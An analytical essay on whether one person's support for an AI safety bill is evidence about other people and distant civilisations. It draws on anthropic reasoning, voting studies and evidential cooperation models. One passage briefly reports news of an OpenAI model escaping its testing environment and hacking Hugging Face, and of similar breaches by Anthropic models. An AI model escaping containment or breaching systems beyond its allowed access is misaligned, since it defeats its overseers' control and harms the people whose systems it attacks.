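The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1999) argued that people can properly infer how common something is from a single observation, because if individual outcomes depend on the overall frequency, they are also evidence of it. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis (the astronomer) and Goodman (2026) give the example of Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She knows from books that Wales and the United States exist, but not how many people live in either. If she starts with a uniform prior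 about the Welsh share of their combined population and learns that she was born in Wales, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Someone who had seen population figures would hardly change her mind on learning where she was born. Brewer and colleagues note that there is far less outside information about life on other planets, so facts about Earth can matter relatively more. The same is true of AI laws on other planets, about which nobody has any information.

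That lack of information is also a problem because nothing else can correct a badly chosen prior. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, measured how much the prior matters when astronomers estimate the chance that life arises on a habitable planet. They used the same evidence, that life exists on Earth, with three different priors, and calculated a lower bound on that chance with 95% confidence. Assuming ten habitable planets in the galaxy, the bound was 11% for a uniform prior, 1.5% for a prior that gave equal weight to every order of magnitude, and about 5 in 10^15 for a prior that favoured very small values.

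Balbi and Lingam also show that a single case can be worthless as evidence because of how someone came by it. If a person draws a ball at random from an urn and it is white, she has some reason to think that white balls are common there. But if she was asleep while someone else drew balls, and he woke her only when a white one came up, she was bound to see a white ball as long as the urn held one. She therefore learns almost nothing about how common they are. The existence of life on Earth is like the second case, because nobody would be on a lifeless planet to notice that it had no life.

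A vote on a particular AI bill is more like drawing one ball at random, because people on Earth could have seen the bill fail, as they did with SB 1047. A problem arises when someone chooses an example after seeing which bills passed. American states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in recent years. If 200 bills each had an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 98%, so the news that some AI law had passed somewhere would be very weak evidence.

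Similar laws also count for less when legislators have copied them. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth (2011)* concludes that finding life that had arisen independently on Mars would greatly reduce the probability that life is very rare. Life that had travelled there from Earth would not be a second case, and New York's law is a bit like life that has travelled. Counting California, New York and Illinois as three separate successes would therefore raise the expected rate too far, from 1/2 to 4/5. Even if the three laws were independent, they would be only an early part of what happens in one civilisation, and r is the rate at which whole civilisations regulate AI well.

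### When a new law is bad news

The calculations so far assume that a law passes because a civilisation is good at regulating. But legislators also pass laws because something has gone wrong, or because they expect it to. Passage could then be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought.

Recent American politics gives this some support. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a federal bill requiring a kill switch for the most powerful models, days after an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In November, 26 members of the House formed an AI safety caucus and cited that breach and similar ones by Anthropic's models in announcing it (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). After Anthropic's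 Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, even the White House, which opposes most AI regulation, briefly considered reviewing models before their release.

None of these signs of alarm is a new law, though. The White House settled for a voluntary scheme. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). California and New York had enacted their laws before any of these events. So a law's passage is also evidence of something beyond alarm, such as legislators being able to agree on a text, and that part is good news.

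In *Where Are They*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues that finding a fossil on Mars would be very bad news, despite being a great scientific discovery. Humans have seen no sign of any other civilisation, so something must prevent most planets from producing one that spreads through space. If life had also started independently on Mars, that would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the obstacle is more likely to lie in our future.

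A law can be bad news even if it does nothing but good. Suppose that the danger from AI is either severe or mild, with a probability of 1/2 each. A bill has an 80% chance of passing if the danger is severe and a 40% chance if it is mild. The world's value in each case is:

| | The bill passes | The bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Severe danger | 40 | 0 |
| Mild danger | 100 | 90 |

The law makes things better in both rows. But if it passes, the probability that the danger is severe is 2/3, and the expected value of the world is 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 100 = 60. If it fails, that probability is only 1/4, and the expected value is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 90 = 67.5. So someone who cares about the world's value should be sorry to hear that the bill has passed.

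EDT can still favor supporting the bill. Suppose her support would add ten percentage points to its chance of passing, however severe the danger is, and she is equally likely to support it at either level of danger. Then supporting the bill is worth 1/2 × 10% × 40 + 1/2 × 10% × 10 = 2.5 more than not supporting it, under both theories. Although passage is worse news than failure, her support is good news because it makes a helpful law more likely and is not evidence about the danger.

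If advanced AI is dangerous because of how the technology works, it is probably also dangerous for distant civilisations that build it. A law that passed here because of that danger would be evidence that more of those civilisations have AI laws, and also that they need them more.

### Favourable and unfavourable conditions

In the last example, passage was bad news even though support was good news. The opposite mistake matters more for the argument about other worlds, because there passage is good news and the supporter wants to treat her support as good news too.

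Suppose that conditions are either favourable or unfavourable to AI regulation, and that they are the same everywhere. Perhaps, for instance, AI either does or does not develop slowly enough for lawmakers to keep up. She gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. The bill's chance of passing depends on the conditions and on what she does:

| | Favourable conditions | Unfavourable conditions |
|---|---|---|
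| She supports the bill | 70% | 30% |
| She does not | 60% | 20% |

Her support raises the chance of passage by ten percentage points in either case. A real letter or donation would add far less, but this figure keeps the arithmetic simple.

Suppose first that she is just as likely to support the bill in favourable conditions as in unfavourable ones. Imagine 1,000 people in her position who support the bill, half of them in each kind of conditions. The bill passes for 350 of those in favourable conditions and 150 of those in unfavourable ones, so 70% of the supporters who see it pass are in favourable conditions. Among 1,000 people who do not support it, also split evenly, the corresponding numbers are 300 and 100, so the share is 75%. Whether or not she supports the bill, its passage is strong evidence that conditions are favourable.

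However, she has to decide before she knows whether the bill will pass, and 500 of the 1,000 supporters are in favourable conditions. The probability of favourable conditions is 50% given that she supports the bill, and the same given that she does not.

It may be surprising that the evidence disappears like this. Her support raises the bill's overall chance of passing from 40% to 50%, and passage raises the probability of favourable conditions. But a bill that has her help depends a little less on conditions, so its passage is weaker evidence that they are favourable (70% instead of 75%). If it fails in spite of her help, that is stronger evidence that they are unfavourable, leaving a 30% chance of favourable conditions instead of 33%. These differences exactly cancel out her better chance of seeing the bill pass:

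- With her support: 50% × 70% + 50% × 30% = 50%
- Without it: 40% × 75% + 60% × 33.3% = 50%

Someone who overlooked this might use a single probability of favourable conditions for each result. If half the people in her position support the bill, that probability is about 72% when the bill passes and 32% when it fails. She might multiply this 40-point gap by the extra 10% chance of passage and conclude that her support raises the probability of favourable conditions by four points, when it does not raise it at all. Similarly, a high thermometer reading is evidence of a warm day, but holding a match to the thermometer is not, even though it makes a high reading more likely.

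The probability of favourable conditions is the same whether or not a person supports the law. Someone who counted the news value of passage in favour of her support would therefore be misapplying EDT, so her mistake is not an objection to EDT.

Now suppose she has a 60% chance of supporting the bill in favourable conditions and a 40% chance in unfavourable ones. With 1,000 people in each set of conditions, 600 support the bill in favourable conditions and 400 in unfavourable ones. So 600 of the 1,000 supporters are in favourable conditions, compared with 400 of the 1,000 non-supporters. Her support now raises the probability of favourable conditions to 60%, and withholding it lowers the probability to 40%.

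| Probability of favourable conditions, given that | Support unrelated to conditions | Support likelier in favourable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 72% | 73% |
| The bill fails | 32% | 31% |
| She supports the bill | 50% | 60% |
| She does not support it | 50% | 40% |

The bill's passage is almost equally strong evidence in both columns, but her support goes from no evidence to quite strong evidence. So knowing how much we can learn about conditions elsewhere from a bill's passage doesn't help us work out how much we can learn from one person's support.

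Suppose that good AI laws in other worlds are 80% likely in favourable conditions and 20% likely in unfavourable ones. In the left-hand column, such laws are 50% likely whether or not she supports the bill, so the evidential shift is zero. In the right-hand column, they are 56% likely if she supports it and 44% likely if she does not, a shift of 12 percentage points. A real shift would surely be much smaller. If her support were 50.1% likely in favourable conditions and 49.9% likely in unfavourable ones, the shift would be 0.12 points.

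The correlation could also run the other way. People may be more likely to write to their representatives when nobody in power seems to be taking AI seriously. If her support were 40% likely in favourable conditions and 60% likely in unfavourable ones, giving it would lower the probability of good laws in other worlds from 56% to 44%. EDT would count this evidence against supporting the bill, even though the bill would still be slightly more likely to pass with her support (46%) than without it (44%), and its passage would be good news about other worlds.

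A governor with a bill on his desk comes closest to choosing passage itself, but his signature is not necessarily evidence of everything that passage is evidence of. He already knows that the legislature has approved the bill and has learned what he can from that. Signing it gives him further evidence about other worlds only if governors like him are more likely to sign when conditions are favourable. The same requirement applies to a letter, although the governor's decision matters far more.

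### The same example as a diagram

A causal diagram gives the same result without any numbers. Each arrow in such a diagram runs from a cause to one of its direct effects. When her support has nothing to do with conditions, there are three arrows:

- conditions → passage
- her support → passage
- conditions → laws in other worlds

Stern explains that two things in these diagrams are independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or they have a common effect that the person already knows about. Her support does not cause laws in other worlds, and nothing in this diagram causes both. The only route between them goes from her support to passage, back along the other arrow to conditions, and then to laws in other worlds. Passage is a common effect of her support and the conditions, so it blocks this route as long as she does not know how the vote went. Learning the result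 unblocks the route, which is why the figure for a bill that has passed is 70% or 75% depending on what she did.

When her support is more likely in favourable conditions, the diagram needs a fourth arrow:

- conditions → her support

Conditions are now a common cause of her support and of laws in other worlds, and her support is evidence about those laws. The new path from her support to those laws first goes backwards along an arrow that points into her act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call this a backdoor path. In their diagram of Newcomb's problem, the path goes from the player's choice back to her disposition to choose that way, then forward to the prediction and the money. To apply EDT, they keep every arrow and ask what is probable given the act. To apply CDT, they treat the act as if someone had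 set it from outside, which removes the arrow into the act and closes the backdoor path, so only the act's effects count.

Suppose instead that we remove the arrow from her support to passage, perhaps because her letter was lost in the post. The letter can no longer help the bill, but the backdoor path remains, so her having written it is exactly as much evidence about other worlds as before. Under EDT, any reason other worlds give her to support the bill does not depend on her affecting it, or even on the bill having any chance of passing.

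The meteorologists revealed one gap in the rule for reading diagrams. Two events with no common cause can still be evidence of each other if the person is unsure of their chances. If a supporter doesn't know how often people who reason as she does decide to back AI laws, her own decision is some evidence about how often they do so in other civilisations. Uncertainty about how often bills pass would not be enough, unless people like her were also more likely to support bills in civilisations where bills pass more often.

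Premise 3 therefore cannot rest on a record of passed laws, however long. It needs some reason to think that one person's decision to support a bill is correlated with other people's decisions, and the easiest place to look for such a correlation is among voters on Earth.

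## One person's political choice as evidence about other people's

Since the 1980s, psychologists and political scientists have studied whether people treat their own choices as evidence about other people's, often in the context of elections.

### The "voter's illusion"

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) ran two experiments to test whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. In the first, 38 undergraduates put a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercising. The experimenters told some of them that people with long life expectancies tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told the rest the opposite. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a summary by political science graduate students, the cover story was that people have one of two types of heart, one healthier than the other, and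 that tolerance after exercise shows which type a person has. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they believed was healthy, although keeping an arm in cold water can't change which type of heart a person has.

In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates imagined that they supported Party A in a country with two parties of 4 million supporters each and 4 million independents. Some read a theory that the independents would decide the election, because both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates. Others read a theory that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win. One vote had the same causal impact under both theories, but students who read the second were more likely to say they would vote. According to Wikisum, they were also more likely to think that their own decision would affect other supporters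 of Party A.

Wikisum objects that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would in a questionnaire about a hypothetical one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people think about voting than of why millions of them vote.

Any student who thought that her vote would make other people vote was mistaken. Tversky later discussed behaviour like the students' with Eldar Shafir in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), which treats choices in Newcomb's problem as failures to reason from consequences and introduces the term "quasi-magical thinking" for acting as if one could influence an outcome without really believing it. But a student who followed EDT would also have been more willing to vote under the second theory, even if she had no false beliefs about what her vote would cause, so willingness to vote doesn't show whether a student was under an illusion.

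The cold-water experiment is a clearer case of error. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) describes one kind of self-deception as intervening in a situation and then treating one's own action as something one merely observed. In four experiments, participants tracked dots as fast as they could after learning that speed was a sign of above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague. A student who grits her teeth to keep her arm in the water has intervened in this way, so how long she lasts is now a sign of how much she wants a healthy heart rather than whether she has one.

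A deliberate feat of endurance is a poor sample of natural endurance, but voting is different because the other voters are also acting on purpose. Many of them will have wondered whether it was worth the trouble and decided to vote, so one person's deliberate vote may be a reasonable sample of theirs.

### False consensus

People who do something tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. The philosopher Sam Fullhart discusses research on this effect in *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024), including a 1985 analysis by Mullen and colleagues of 115 tests of the effect and a 1995 study by Koestner and colleagues of Canada's 1992 referendum.

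Some of the proposed explanations are unflattering. People spend time with others like themselves, their own response comes easily to mind, and they like to think others share it. But people may also be inferring from their own response how others would respond, and Fullhart cites a 1998 review by Joachim Krueger as evidence that this inference can be good. People's estimates of how common a response is in a larger group tend to become more accurate when someone asks them how they themselves would respond.

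So a difference of opinion between voters and non-voters need not be a sign of bias. Suppose two people have no idea how many of their fellow citizens vote and treat every turnout rate as equally likely. If one votes and the other does not, and each counts their own choice as a single observation, the voter should expect a turnout of 2/3 and the non-voter 1/3. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, though neither has reasoned badly. It would be a mistake for them to disagree by that much after seeing the turnout figures for the last ten elections.

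### How many votes one vote is evidence of

The same reasoning gives a formula for how much a person's choice should change her estimate of what others will do. Suppose that she regards herself as a typical member of some group, and that her best guess of the group's turnout is m. Let σ be the standard deviation of her estimate, which is roughly how far off she expects it to be. Then the probability that another member votes is:

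- if she votes: m + σ² / m
- if she does not: m − σ² / (1 − m)

The difference between the two is σ² / (m × (1 − m)). The table applies this to a group of 4 million, the size of Party A in the experiment, with an expected turnout of 60%.

| Her uncertainty about turnout (σ) | Difference her choice makes to expected turnout | Difference in expected votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 4.2 points | about 167,000 |
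| 2 points | 0.17 points | about 6,700 |
| 0.2 points | 0.0017 points | about 67 |
| 0.02 points | 0.000017 points | less than 1 |

Someone who follows politics might be able to guess turnout among her party's supporters to within a couple of points. If so, the second row applies, and her vote is evidence of thousands of others. If each vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, 6,700 extra votes would raise her party's chance of winning by about one in 1,500. Far fewer people would be enough in the invented example of the AI bill, where an extra one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of passage was worth 1,000 units to the supporter. If each supporter had the same one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive, 100 more supporters would provide it.

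These numbers depend heavily on assuming that she is a typical member of the group, as if chosen at random. She is not, because she knows things about herself that she does not know about the others. She may know that she has a cold, or that she has voted in every election since she turned 18. If such facts determine whether she votes, her vote is evidence only about people to whom they also apply. In *Newcomb’s Paradox of Voting*, Shevlin imagines the opposite extreme, a voter whose choice is exceptionally strong statistical evidence of how many other Americans vote. Her vote has no more causal power than anyone else's, and most of the people it is evidence about have already voted or decided not to.

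### Grafstein and acting out of character

The political scientist Robert Grafstein made this correlation the basis of a theory of why people vote. Wikisum's *Grafstein*, which summarises his 1991 article "An Evidential Decision Theory of Turnout", begins with an analogy. Suppose I want to intercept a colleague on his way to work, and his preferences are almost the same as mine. I can ask myself which route I would take from his house to the office, and wait for him along it. Similarly, if I belong to a political group whose members are like me, my decision to vote is a sign that they will vote too. My group is large enough to affect the result even though I am not, so my expected utility can be higher conditional on my voting than on my staying at home. Most of the article is a formal proof that if people reason this way, turnout will settle at levels like those in real elections. Theories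 in which people vote only to cast the deciding vote have trouble explaining those levels.

Grafstein returned to the subject in a chapter for a Cambridge University Press book on Newcomb's problem. He told the University of Georgia, in *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote*, that the problem is not esoteric and bears on many political and social decisions, most notably voting.

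The colleague analogy has a weakness. I find my colleague by working out which route I like best. If I then made myself take a route I disliked, I would have no reason to think that he had changed his route too. Wikisum makes the same objection about voting. Someone who wants to vote can infer that people like her probably want to vote too, but if she wants to stay at home and votes anyway because it would be good news, she can't infer that others like her have also overcome their reluctance.

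Grafstein acknowledged that an agent can act out of character and so "foil the statistical dependence". But he argued that this could not be her expected, rational behaviour, because people can't change their type just by willing it. Wikisum raises the possibility that this concession defeats his theory. If a reluctant voter can't change her type, her vote is a poor guide to what others of her type will do.

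The objection is right about some people and wrong about others. Suppose a million people feel reluctant to vote, and each of them considers the same reasons for going anyway. Whether those reasons are enough to overcome the reluctance is itself uncertain, and one person who finds that they are has learned something about the rest. In that case the correlation survives, but between people's responses to the reasons instead of their first inclinations. If she voted because of something peculiar to her, such as a bet with her sister, there is nothing for the others to share. (Some defenders of taking both boxes go further and hold that a person's knowledge of her own motives removes the evidence entirely.)

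### A vote in a safe state

Fullhart applies EDT to the question of whether people ought to vote, using an imaginary American election between Daisy and a much worse candidate, Donald. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Voting takes time and trouble, and is not worth it unless it improves the outcome.
2. In most places one vote has very little chance of deciding the election.
3. The factors that lead one person to vote for Daisy also influence many other people.
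4. Her vote is therefore evidence that others will vote for Daisy, including people in states where the result is in doubt.
5. Daisy is therefore more likely to win given that she votes than given that she does not.
6. If the improvement in Daisy's chances is worth more than the trouble of voting, EDT recommends voting.

The clearest example is a voter in a safe state like New Jersey, where forecasters expect Daisy to get between 56% and 64% of the vote and put her chance of winning the state well above 99%. (These are *The Economist*'s figures for Joe Biden in 2020.) The voter's ballot will almost certainly change nothing, so under CDT she should stay at home. Under EDT she may still have a reason to vote, because people like her also live in swing states.

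Fullhart draws on the work of Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan for a one in ten million chance that a swing-state voter decides the election, and grants that this may be enough to justify voting under CDT. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argue that the chance of deciding an election is often enough. In an election with n voters where each candidate expects between 47% and 53% of the vote, the chance that one vote decides the result is about 1 / (0.12 × n). With a million voters, someone who would personally gain $10,000 from the right result gains less than ten cents in expectation by voting. But if a third of the population votes and the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, one vote is worth about $250 to the population in expectation. This figure doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, because the number of people who benefit grows as fast as the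 chance of deciding the result shrinks. A voter who gives other people's benefits a tenth of the weight of her own should vote if it costs her less than $25.

AI laws fit this reasoning well because a California law that made AI models safer could benefit people who have no vote there. A vote can also be much more likely to decide a smaller election. *What makes voters turn out* reports an estimate by Mulligan and Hunter that about one in every 100,000 votes for Congress, and one in every 15,000 for state legislatures, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. If a state legislator had a one in a hundred chance of deciding whether an AI bill passed, a vote for her would have roughly a one in 1.5 million chance of deciding it. That is below the one in a million chance above which support was worthwhile on causal grounds alone in the invented example.

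The counterpart of New Jersey is a district whose legislator is certain to back the bill. If a constituent of Scott Wiener's had written to ask him to vote for SB 53, his own bill, her letter would not have affected his vote. It could still have been evidence that people like her were writing to undecided legislators.

Step 3 needs more support than Fullhart gives it. Fullhart points out that Americans who vote Republican are more likely to be white, male, rural and without a college degree, while Democrats are more often non-white, female, urban and college-educated. So people in the same group tend to vote alike. But a voter already knows which groups she belongs to and can look up how they voted last time. Her vote is new evidence only about what those records don't settle, such as how many group members will turn out this year. This is the uncertainty in the table of expected votes, and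 demographic averages don't show how large it is or how much of it her choice would resolve.

### The costs other people pay

If a supporter's letter is evidence that 100 other people are writing letters, it is also evidence that 100 other people are giving up an afternoon. *Rationality of voting in elections* makes this point about voting. Someone who thinks of herself as deciding for a group of similar people should weigh the time and effort they would all spend voting against the consequences of all their votes.

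This greatly changes the sums in the invented example, where each supporter had an expected effect worth 10 and a cost of 100. A hundred additional supporters would have an expected effect worth 1,000 and a total cost of 10,000. If the original supporter cares about their costs as much as her own, the news value of her support is 101 × (10 − 100), or −9,090. That is 101 times the loss of 90 under CDT. The evidence favours support only if she gives the others' costs less than a tenth of the weight she gives her own.

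For an impartial person, then, the correlation often leaves the recommendation unchanged. It strengthens her reason to give support if support is worthwhile for each of the people she resembles, and her reason to withhold it otherwise.

The safe-state case avoids this problem. Suppose her own letter has no chance of affecting the bill, but the 100 people like her live in districts where a letter has a two-in-a-million chance of doing so. Each of their letters has an expected benefit of 200 and a cost of 100. The news that all 100 of them write is therefore worth a net 10,000, compared with the 100 her own letter costs her, so EDT favours writing and CDT does not.

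Another exception arises when the correlated group is large enough to change the result by itself. For example, a bill might be sure to fail unless at least 1,000 more people support it, so no individual has any chance of being pivotal. But if her support were evidence that 2,000 others would support it too, the group would pay about 200,000 for a law worth a hundred million. However, a correlation that strong would be remarkable.

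### What polls already show

Fullhart considers the objection that a single vote is trivial evidence next to polls and past results. He replies that the outcome in many American states remains in doubt despite all the polling, so a vote can still be evidence about it. Many voters also don't know what the polls show, and EDT uses the probabilities a person has. Finally, information about other people can strengthen the correlation between a voter's choice and theirs as well as weaken it. A voter might discover that she has voted for the winner in every past election, or that other voters are weighing the same considerations.

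This is true, but it shows only that some evidence may be left. *Rationality of voting in elections* is more pessimistic. By election day, a voter has seen how many people like her voted in previous elections, and perhaps heard from a friend who voted that morning. The page compares her to someone playing a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. That player can see whether the million is there before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Likewise, what the voter already knows about similar people would screen off much of the evidence her own vote could have given her about them.

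The comparison is too strong for most elections. Past turnout is not this year's turnout, so the voter has seen only part of what is in the box. In the table, as her uncertainty σ falls from 2 points to 0.2, the number of votes her choice is evidence of falls from about 6,700 to 67, so a tenfold drop in uncertainty reduces the evidence a hundredfold. Good polling therefore greatly weakens the evidential argument even when it leaves some doubt about who will win.

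The supporter of an AI bill has less information. A poll may have asked whether people like her favour regulating AI, but favouring a bill is very different from writing a letter about it, and letters to legislators about AI have no official record comparable to decades of turnout figures. Her own decision can therefore be stronger evidence about whether others will write. Once the legislators have announced how they will vote, her decision can add little, because she was interested in other people's letters as evidence of whether the bill would pass.

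### When the other side turns out too

The same issue may motivate both sides to vote. Daisy's plan to raise taxes on the rich might bring out her supporters and just as many of Donald's, who want to stop her. A vote for Daisy would then be evidence of higher turnout on both sides, and the only good news would be the chance that the vote itself was decisive.

Fullhart replies that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that many collective problems do not involve two large, hostile camps. This is fair, but partial cancellation also matters, and the effects on the other side can be larger. Suppose that each side has 4 million supporters, that she expects 60% of each to vote, and that her estimate for each has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The table shows how the expected gain to her side's margin depends on the correlation between the two turnouts.

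| Correlation between the two sides' turnout | Expected gain in her side's margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 6,700 votes |
| 0.5 | about 3,300 |
| 0.9 | about 670 |
| 1 | 0 |

The last row matches the theory in Quattrone and Tversky's experiment that both parties' supporters turn out equally and independents decide the election. Fewer students said they would vote under that theory, as EDT would recommend.

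If turnout varies more among her opponents than on her own side, her vote can be evidence that her side will do worse. With a standard deviation of 3 points for the opponents and a correlation of 0.8 between the two sides' turnout, her vote is evidence of about 6,700 more votes for her side and 8,000 more against it. Leaving aside the small direct effect of her vote, this is bad news for her side, and EDT counts it as a reason to stay at home. Fullhart acknowledges in a note that political polarisation may strengthen the correlation between the two sides' turnout, and that its overall effect on the news value of a vote is hard to judge.

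Much of the opposition to AI bills comes from companies and the political funds they back, and a citizen's letter is weak evidence about how a company's executives make decisions. But if letters in favour of a bill make it look likely to pass, the industry may spend more to defeat it, as Neyman assumed when he took 10% off the value of a donation to Bores. This is an ordinary causal effect of many people's support, so a supporter who counts those people's letters as good news must also count the reaction to them. The case is different when the same event moves both sides. If news of an AI accident prompts her to write, it may also prompt companies to prepare for a fight, and her letter is then some evidence of both reactions.

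### The voter who always backs losers

EDT can also favour voting for the worse candidate. Fullhart describes an undecided voter who votes more or less at random and finds that the candidate he votes for always loses. Given that record, in an election between Daisy and Donald, Daisy is more likely to win if he votes for Donald, so under EDT he should vote for Donald if he wants Daisy to win.

Fullhart accepts this as odd but unsurprising in a theory that ranks acts by the news they bring, and argues that it may apply to a few people but can't apply to most. If one voter's choice is anti-correlated with those of nine others, each of the nine voters' choices is still positively correlated with eight people's and anti-correlated with only one person's.

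Such a record is also a poor guide because it can arise by chance. A person who votes at random between two equally matched candidates has a 1 in 256 chance of backing the loser eight times in a row. Among 100,000 such voters, about 390 will have done so. Unless something explains the pattern, the voter has no good reason to expect it to continue, and EDT does not require him to act on a coincidence.

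Campaigners send their most urgent appeals when a bill is in trouble, so a supporter of AI bills who writes letters only in response to appeals will mostly write about bills that fail. The bills' prospects explain this correlation between her letters and failure, and she can usually find out what those prospects are. Once she knows that a bill is in trouble, her decision to write is not a further sign that it will fail, and may be a sign that other people are answering the same appeal.

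### Choosing because of the argument

Research on false consensus suggests that a person's own response is some guide to other people's. It does not measure how good a guide her choice is when she makes it because of what it would indicate about them. *Rationality of voting in elections* raises this problem for people who vote because of logical decision theory, a relative of EDT in which a person chooses as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Very few people have heard of the theory, so those who vote because of it may belong to a group too small for the theory to recommend voting.

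The page also suggests an answer. Most voters have ordinary reasons for voting, such as wanting the better candidate to win and feeling that everyone should do their part. Someone who had those reasons all along, but didn't act on them because she accepted CDT, might use EDT only to remove that obstacle. She would then be voting for much the same reasons as millions of others.

Two supporters of an AI bill could therefore write identical letters that are evidence of very different things. One writes because she thinks the bill would prevent disasters, and she resembles everyone else who thinks so. The other was not going to write until she read about EDT. Suppose that 1,000 people are in her position, that she expects 60% of them to write, and that her estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. By the same formula as before, her letter is evidence of about 42 other letters.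 If she thinks the argument persuades almost nobody else, her letter is evidence of hardly any others.

To find out which supporter most people resemble, researchers would have to give the evidential argument to people who did not intend to act, record what each person decided, and test how well one person's decision predicted the others'. Quattrone and Tversky came closest, but they compared the average intentions of students who had read different theories. Their result shows that people respond to the news value of a vote, but not how many other votes a student could reasonably have inferred from her own.

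## Whether choices here are evidence about choices in distant civilisations

Two voters in one country watch the same news and hear the same speeches, so one voter's choice can easily be evidence about the other's. People in distant civilisations have never heard of American politics. If a supporter's choice on Earth is evidence about theirs, it must be because she and they reason in similar ways. Premise 3 of the argument for supporting a bill therefore needs three things to be true:

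- The universe contains a very large number of other civilisations.
- Some people in them reason about choices like hers much as she does.
- Her choice is evidence about what those people choose.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, thinks the universe is probably large enough to contain many civilisations, and that some of them likely contain agents very similar to humans. These civilisations could all be in one universe if it extends far enough.

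It is harder to show that her choice is evidence about theirs. In a large enough universe, some people very like the supporter back AI laws and others equally like her do not. Both groups exist whatever she does, so her choice can only be evidence of how common each choice is among people like her, just as one person's vote can be evidence of her party's turnout.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) starts from the same premises. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, points out that neither of the proposal's two main ideas seems to matter much by itself. Many people believe that the universe is vast but see no practical consequence, because they can affect only a small part of it. Many would cooperate with a near-copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma but never expect to meet one. The two ideas may matter together, because a vast universe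 may contain many near-copies.

### Oesterheld's donation game

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) combines these ideas. It begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each replies with C or D without communicating with the others. A player who replies C gives every other player $2, while a player who replies D gets $5 herself. The players care only about their own money, and they know from the letter that they all think in similar ways about strange problems like this one.

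Each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and $5 if everyone replies D. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D, so CDT recommends D. Oesterheld thinks that players who reason alike should reply C, because one player's C reply is evidence that the others will reply C too. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation "superrationality".

As in Lewis's game, the correlation does not have to be perfect. If d is the evidential shift for each of the other players, a player who replies C gives up 5 but can expect 19 × 2 × d more from the others, so EDT favours C when d is greater than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 1,001 players, the threshold would be 0.25 percentage points.

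Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. They have no such evidence about people in other worlds. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to people with her values, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to people with other values. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a fascinating but miserable world, where she could relieve a lot of suffering while giving up little of what she values. If the two reason alike, the first person's generosity is evidence of the art lover's. Suppose the art lover's generosity would be worth 100 to the first person. Then the first person should give up her 1 if doing so raises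 the probability of that generosity by more than one percentage point.

Oesterheld argues that a person should help even agents who can't help her, because her choice may also be correlated with the choices of agents who can help her but whom she can't help. To get the full benefit, all the cooperating agents should pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's values. This requires them to care about what happens outside their own worlds and to be able to learn something about each other's values. Oesterheld thinks they can get at least weak evidence of those values by studying how evolution and culture shape values.

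His practical recommendations are mostly general: promote cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and make sure that future superintelligent AI reasons correctly about decision theory. An AI safety law might contribute to the last aim, but one about incident reports and safety protocols does not do so directly.

### When a compromise pays

Treutlein turned ECL into a bargaining problem. Each player lives in a different world and has a "type", which consists of her values and her circumstances. She knows her own type but not the others'. The model makes three main assumptions:

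- Each player's total utility is the sum of what every player contributes to it. This suits someone who wants as much well-being as possible in the universe, but not someone who wants the highest average.
- Only the players' types matter, and it makes no difference which player has which type.
- All players start with the same probabilities for the types, and their beliefs differ only because each has learned her own type.

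With a very large number of players, what one player does for her own values in her own world is a negligible part of what she cares about. Almost everything depends on what all the others do. If she joins a compromise, that is evidence that players of other types will do more for her values, but also that players of her own type will do less for them. For two types, let q be the probability that another player has the other type. The compromise benefits her when:

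q × (gain from each player of the other type) > (1 − q) × (loss from each player of her own type)

If she is certain that everyone has her type, q is zero and she has no one to trade with.

Treutlein examined how quickly the gains shrink as q falls. A simple version shows why they can shrink very fast. Give each player one unit of resources, and suppose that the value each type gets is the square root of the resources a player spends on it. Without a compromise, a player expects 1 − q from each of the others. If everyone spends a share x on the other type's values, she expects (1 − q) × √(1 − x) + q × √x. The best share is q² / ((1 − q)² + q²), which gives:

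| Probability that another player has the other type (q) | Best share to spend on the other type's values | Gain compared with no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

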